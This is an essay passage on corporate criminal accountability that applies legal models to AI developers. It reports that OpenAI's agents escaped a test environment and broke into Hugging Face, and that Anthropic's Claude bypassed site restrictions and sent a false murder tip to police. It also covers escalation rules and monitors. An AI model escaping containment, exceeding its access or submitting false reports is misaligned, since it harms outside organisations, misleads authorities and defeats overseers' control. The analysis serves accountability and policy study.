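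Braithwaite argues that undertakings work when victims, campaigners and the regulator press hard, and fail when industry has captured the regulator. This fits both groups of cases, but it also allows a supporter to credit every success to the undertaking and blame every failure on the regulator. To test the explanation, someone would have to measure a regulator's independence before looking at the results. In the meantime, a legislature considering the model should assume that some of its regulators will be weak, and ask what agreements they would make.

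### Naming the responsible manager in advance

Financial regulators have developed another part of the model by requiring firms to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm gives its regulator a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If misconduct occurs in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime also requires similar statements.

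If a bank misleads thousands of borrowers, the regulator therefore knows at once which manager to ask. But it still has to show that the manager's supervision was inadequate, and the bank may have good records of meetings at which nobody asked a difficult question. We also can't infer from a name on file how often regulators penalise the person named, or whether customers are safer.

The British rules already cover AI that financial firms use. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, recounts that the two UK financial regulators consulted on whether firms should name a separate senior manager for AI, and that most of the feedback was against it. The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI in it. The manager in charge of retail lending is therefore accountable for a system that helps decide who gets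 a loan, even if their job description hasn't changed. The manager must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the system.

That seems sensible, since a separate head of AI might know little about lending, and the lending manager could blame the head of AI for every bad decision. But a lending manager may not understand the system well enough to supervise it. Noon, who advises company boards on AI, finds that many organisations have an AI policy but cannot say who would answer for it if a particular system caused harm. He recommends a register that gives every system a named owner and a review date.

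These regimes also leave out much of the Accountability Model. They concentrate on senior managers at regulated firms, so they do not cover the engineers at an outside supplier who built the lending system. Fisse and Braithwaite would include the supplier if it had contributed to an offence. Naming one manager may also make it easier for a firm to stop looking for others who were responsible.

### Research on deterrence

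The best available summaries suggest that punishing companies does not work reliably, which adds to the need for these arrangements. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, relies heavily on a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier research. The chapter reports that passing new laws has no effect by itself and that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently. Fines seem to work only briefly, and only when very high. Penalties from regulators appear to reduce offending by individuals, but their effects on companies vary widely.

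A 2016 systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which pooled studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies and combinations of these, provisionally supports Braithwaite's preference for a mix of measures. The difference between individuals and companies in the handbook chapter gives some support to regulators who pursue people as well as companies, but less to Rakoff's confidence in prison. The chapter stresses that the research allows few firm recommendations, and neither review isolates what happens when the law orders a company to discipline its own staff.

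To find that out, researchers would need to compare companies under such an order with similar companies that only paid a fine, and measure offending in a way that did not depend on how closely each company was watched. The American settlements don't allow this comparison, because prosecutors choose which companies get them and are more likely to choose cooperative ones.

The closest thing to an encouraging result comes from police departments. Braithwaite cites Allison Chappell's finding that new civil rights filings fell by 23–36% after 23 agencies under federal litigation agreed to consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements. Monitors under these decrees usually report to the court and the public. Garrett wants similar openness for corporate agreements, over which judges have had little control. Police departments are very different from companies, and a fall in lawsuits may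 not mean an equal fall in misconduct. Still, the finding is a reason to try court supervision and public reports together before concluding that negotiated reform fails.

### The case against blame

Christopher Hodges, a professor of justice systems at Oxford, thinks these methods rest on a mistaken premise. He argues that most people at work do not intend to break the law. They make decisions too quickly, ignore evidence that they were wrong, or persuade themselves that they are complying when they obviously are not. The threat of punishment does little to correct such mistakes and gives people a reason to hide them.

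Hodges's main example is civil aviation, which has built an open culture around safety. A pilot who reports nearly landing on the wrong runway gives the airline a chance to change the lighting or the training before another pilot lands there. If the pilot would be fired for reporting it, the airline might learn about the problem only after a crash. Hodges thinks that financial regulators undermine themselves by asking firms for openness while threatening managers with sanctions. He also criticises the Royal Commission for calling for public punishment without citing evidence that it deters.

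Braithwaite and Hodges disagree less than their language suggests about how to treat an honest mistake that someone reports promptly. Accountability, as Braithwaite uses the word, need not be punitive. Hodges does not want to abolish consequences, and the aviation model he admires includes them.

Bankers may also have less reason to report fraud than pilots have to report dangerous faults that could kill them. A banker who hides a profitable fraud may get a bonus. The Royal Commission concluded that the pursuit of profit and personal gain drove the conduct in almost every case it examined. If that is right, an amnesty for honest reports would not sway people who were profiting from their silence.

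Even so, Hodges's objection is a serious problem for an order to identify everyone responsible. Braithwaite's list of possible consequences includes dismissal and reassignment, which most employees would regard as punishment. A company could promise to protect anyone who reports a mistake early and to discipline only those who conceal one. But employees are less likely to believe that promise, and so to speak up, when a regulator may later require the company to name those responsible.

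## Who should answer inside an AI company

In a footnote to his 2022 article, Braithwaite connects the Accountability Model to AI. He refers to work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on "responsibility gaps", cases in which blaming every guilty individual still leaves part of a harm unaccounted for. He expects such ideas to matter more "as more of the worst crimes are executed through algorithmic corporate agency". Fisse and Braithwaite did not write about AI developers in 1993, so what their model would require of one has to be inferred from its general principles.

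The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other people's systems during testing. An AI model is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The obvious candidates to answer in its place are the company, its senior officers, and everyone who contributed.

### Making the company answer

American and English rules on corporate crime both require a human wrongdoer whose guilt the law can pass on to the company. An AI model is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and the law does not treat it as having a guilty mind. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, concludes that what OpenAI's agents did in July was criminal in substance but out of the law's reach. Slabe, a former lawyer who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, proposes a new corporate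 crime to fill the gap.

The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then escape conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe takes this structure from Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, under which a company that fails to prevent fraud, for example, is guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. He puts the burden of proving the defence on the company because it holds the evidence.

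Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment records while looking for a shortcut in an unrelated task. Nobody at the developer intended this or knew about it, so a charge that requires intent would fail. Under the new offence, the prosecutor would need to prove only the hospital's losses and their link to the developer's system. The developer would then have to explain in open court how it had tried to contain the agent and why nobody had stopped it.

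Slabe rejects strict liability for this crime. He argues that convicting a developer that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and could discourage useful work. He would accept strict liability for simpler breaches, such as missing a deadline for reporting an incident.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead adapt the existing American doctrine. He argues that when a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. All of corporate criminal law would then apply to AI at once, and a company could not avoid liability by giving an employee's work to software.

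Slabe objects that under this rule the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove, and prosecutors would have to fit the behaviour of software to the elements of existing crimes. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, adds the difficulty of deciding whether the AI acted within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's agents were working on a test that OpenAI had set, but they used means that nobody had authorised.

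Petrin, a law professor at York University in Toronto, sees less need for new rules. He thinks courts can generally trace harm from AI to a corporate failure in areas such as design, testing or supervision. He finds only two narrow gaps, one for harm that nobody could have foreseen despite reasonable care and one for offences that require an intent or knowledge nobody had. He favours judging the enterprise as a whole against an objective standard of care, which is close to Fisse and Braithwaite's idea of corporate negligence. He thinks AI may eventually push the law towards a system in which managers' personal fault "will play a marginal role".

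That forecast is about liability, and managers' decisions could matter just as much as before. If a company tested its product badly, someone chose the tests and someone approved the release. A conviction under Slabe's offence could bring probation and a supervised compliance programme, which would do more than a fine. But it would still leave the company to decide who within it should answer, which is Fisse and Braithwaite's main complaint about enterprise liability.

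### Making senior officers answer

A company with billions of dollars in revenue may treat a large fine as a cost of doing business. The executive who decides how long safety testing lasts may take a possible personal conviction more seriously. In American law, the Park doctrine already allows courts to convict executives in some cases without proof that they knew about the offence.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drug law, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was the president of a supermarket chain that kept food in a rat-infested warehouse. As Slabe explains, the Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, but allowed a defence for officers who could show they were powerless to prevent the violation.

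A similar rule for AI companies would spare prosecutors much of the work of tracing responsibility. They would need to show only that a particular executive had the authority to delay the test or pay for better monitoring, without having to find out who misread an alert. Executives would also have a reason to ask awkward questions, since ignorance would no longer protect them.

The meaning of "powerless" is less clear when a model does something that surprises everyone. An executive might truthfully say that nobody knew how to control the model, but this defence would be weak if the company knew about the risk, because someone who can't control a model can usually still decline to run it.

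Fairness is a bigger problem. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. A long prison sentence for harm that an executive neither intended nor knew about would go well beyond that. Fisse objected in 1986 to convicting individuals on a lower standard of fault. The Australian workplace manslaughter laws take a middle course by requiring negligence, and officers convicted under them can face up to 25 years in prison.

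Executives can also face civil claims, including claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Petrin finds that judges have given almost no specific guidance on what directors must do about AI, and suggests that rulings against companies will help provide it. If courts decide that a careful company would have tested a product in a certain way, a director who never asked about testing will be harder to defend.

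According to Slabe, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would introduce transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. In either kind of case, such records could help show what an executive knew and when.

### Making the company trace responsibility

Fisse and Braithwaite would make the company identify everyone who contributed to an offence, under supervision and under threat of a harsher penalty if it fails. This suits AI companies in one respect, because they hold nearly all the evidence, including transcripts of what their models did and internal messages about what their staff decided.

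This only works if staff write their decisions down. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about testing and governance at AI companies makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. They want companies to define roles in decisions about risk, and to document the trade-offs and the reasons for them. They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They also argue that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That is plausible for a careful company, but records could help convict a careless one, which therefore has a reason not to keep them.

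Responsibility can also extend beyond one company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An inquiry confined to Anthropic could hardly establish what the partner had understood. Fisse and Braithwaite would include the partner if it had contributed to an offence, just as they include auditors.

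The law on AI may not yet give regulators the threat of prosecution that the Accountability Model needs. An agency can demand an accountability agreement only when it has enough evidence to prosecute, and Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did. The offence he proposes is therefore less opposed to the model than it seems, because it could supply a threat that regulators could use to reach the people whom a corporate conviction would miss.

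### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and published its findings on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike helped check its understanding of the incident. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately studied the agents' behaviour.

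Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their study in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked unpaid at OpenAI over a total of six days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they were free to say whether it had removed anything important. They say it removed nothing important, except where they note it.

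Those are fairly good terms for a study of AI agents. But the study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents during training, so the outsiders could not vouch for how OpenAI's staff had handled the first warnings.

OpenAI itself identifies several of those warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI then dealt with an outage the agents had caused and restarted the tests on 7 July, while the leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. The agents got into Hugging Face two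 weeks after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

These passages identify people by team or role. Anyone drawing up an accountability agreement would start there and ask whom the team told in May, what rule the on-call staff were applying in June, who approved the restart, and who decided that these tests did not need the monitoring OpenAI used on much of its other work. The answers might clear the on-call staff. If nobody had told them when to stop a run, most of the responsibility would lie with whoever should have written the rule. OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons, and it is reviewing its response to such incidents separately, so the report is not evidence of whether anyone was disciplined.

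OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If responders to a severe alert cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also paused some training, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Deciding in advance who can stop a run is close to what Fisse and Braithwaite ask of companies. At a higher level, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses safeguards and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. It is harder to hold an advisory committee responsible than a person who decides, so a regulator would want to know which executive accepts or rejects the group's advice.

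Under Fisse's doctrine of reactive fault, OpenAI's later conduct looks much better than its earlier conduct. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made its involvement public the day after. A court would have to decide whether the problem came to light on 19 July or with the alert of 27 June.

Public officials may be able to compel OpenAI to disclose more than it has chosen to publish. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed the company in August under consumer-protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. Slabe considers that a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry,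 which is a good reason not to rely on victims to demand answers. He also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

### Anthropic and the false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution, but it makes the company's own account harder for outsiders to check.

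Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They said that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. A harm this small would probably fall below the threshold for Slabe's offence, so a company could have many such incidents without a court examining its safeguards.

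To judge the delay, a regulator would need to know when someone at Anthropic first noticed the tip. If staff found it in early October, the company monitored its model poorly but reported the problem quickly. If they found it in July and waited, the failure would be much more serious, and different people would be responsible for it.

Anthropic groups the cases by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data. This helps engineers correct the model, but to trace responsibility, the company would also have to group the cases by the human decisions behind them. In the Philadelphia case, Claude's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Someone designed that exercise and let the model act on live sites, and someone should have been checking what it submitted.

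Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Cutting web access removed an immediate danger without anyone having to settle who was at fault, so a company can reasonably make repairs first and trace responsibility afterwards.

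Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), but a meeting alone does not oblige a company to hand over records. State attorneys general might be able to use consumer-protection powers like those Alabama used against OpenAI, depending on the state's law and the facts.

### What the disagreement turns on

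The case for tracing responsibility depends on whether anyone can find human fault when a system acted by itself. Petrin expects this to become harder as AI becomes more autonomous and people become less involved in what it does. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own account includes a dated alert, advice to carry on and a restart. An inquiry could examine those decisions without fully explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

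Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. That may be enough to hold a company liable, but blaming a particular manager takes evidence of what that manager knew and could have done. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. If he is right, plaintiffs will have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, so courts will examine human decisions closely in claims against companies too. Sometimes everyone will have taken reasonable care, and an inquiry should then be free to conclude that nobody deserves discipline, although a company ordered to find culprits may fear that the regulator won't believe that conclusion.

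Whether a firm can investigate itself depends on what it is investigating. OpenAI published embarrassing facts, including the advice not to stop the run, and three outsiders could not have reconstructed months of activity in six days. But Slabe complains that accountability rests on a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit. A firm's investigation of itself is probably least reliable when it concerns senior people. Employees can report an on-call engineer's mistake fairly easily, but would find it much harder to report that an executive's timetable had left no time for monitoring. An outside monitor could investigate that only if it had the power to choose whom to interview and to read internal messages as well as the agents' transcripts.

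Naming people might also make companies less willing to look for problems. According to Slabe, Anthropic reviewed its test records after the Hugging Face breach and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. A researcher who expected such a search to end a colleague's career might search less thoroughly. Hodges's argument against blame is strong here, because some incidents leave no victim who knows enough to complain. Transcripts reduce the need for confessions about what an agent did, but an engineer who fears blame can still give advice by phone instead of in writing.

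A reporting deadline might help, with strict liability for missing it, as Slabe would allow. If the deadline ran from the moment any employee recognised an incident, hiding it would be riskier for the company than reporting it. The regulator could learn in confidence who was responsible, and publish names only where someone had concealed the problem or repeatedly neglected it. The law would also have to protect an employee who reported an incident against a manager's wishes, since that employee might be the only witness to when the company learned of it. A deadline would not bring to light an incident that nobody had looked for, such as the three intrusions Anthropic found when it searched its records.
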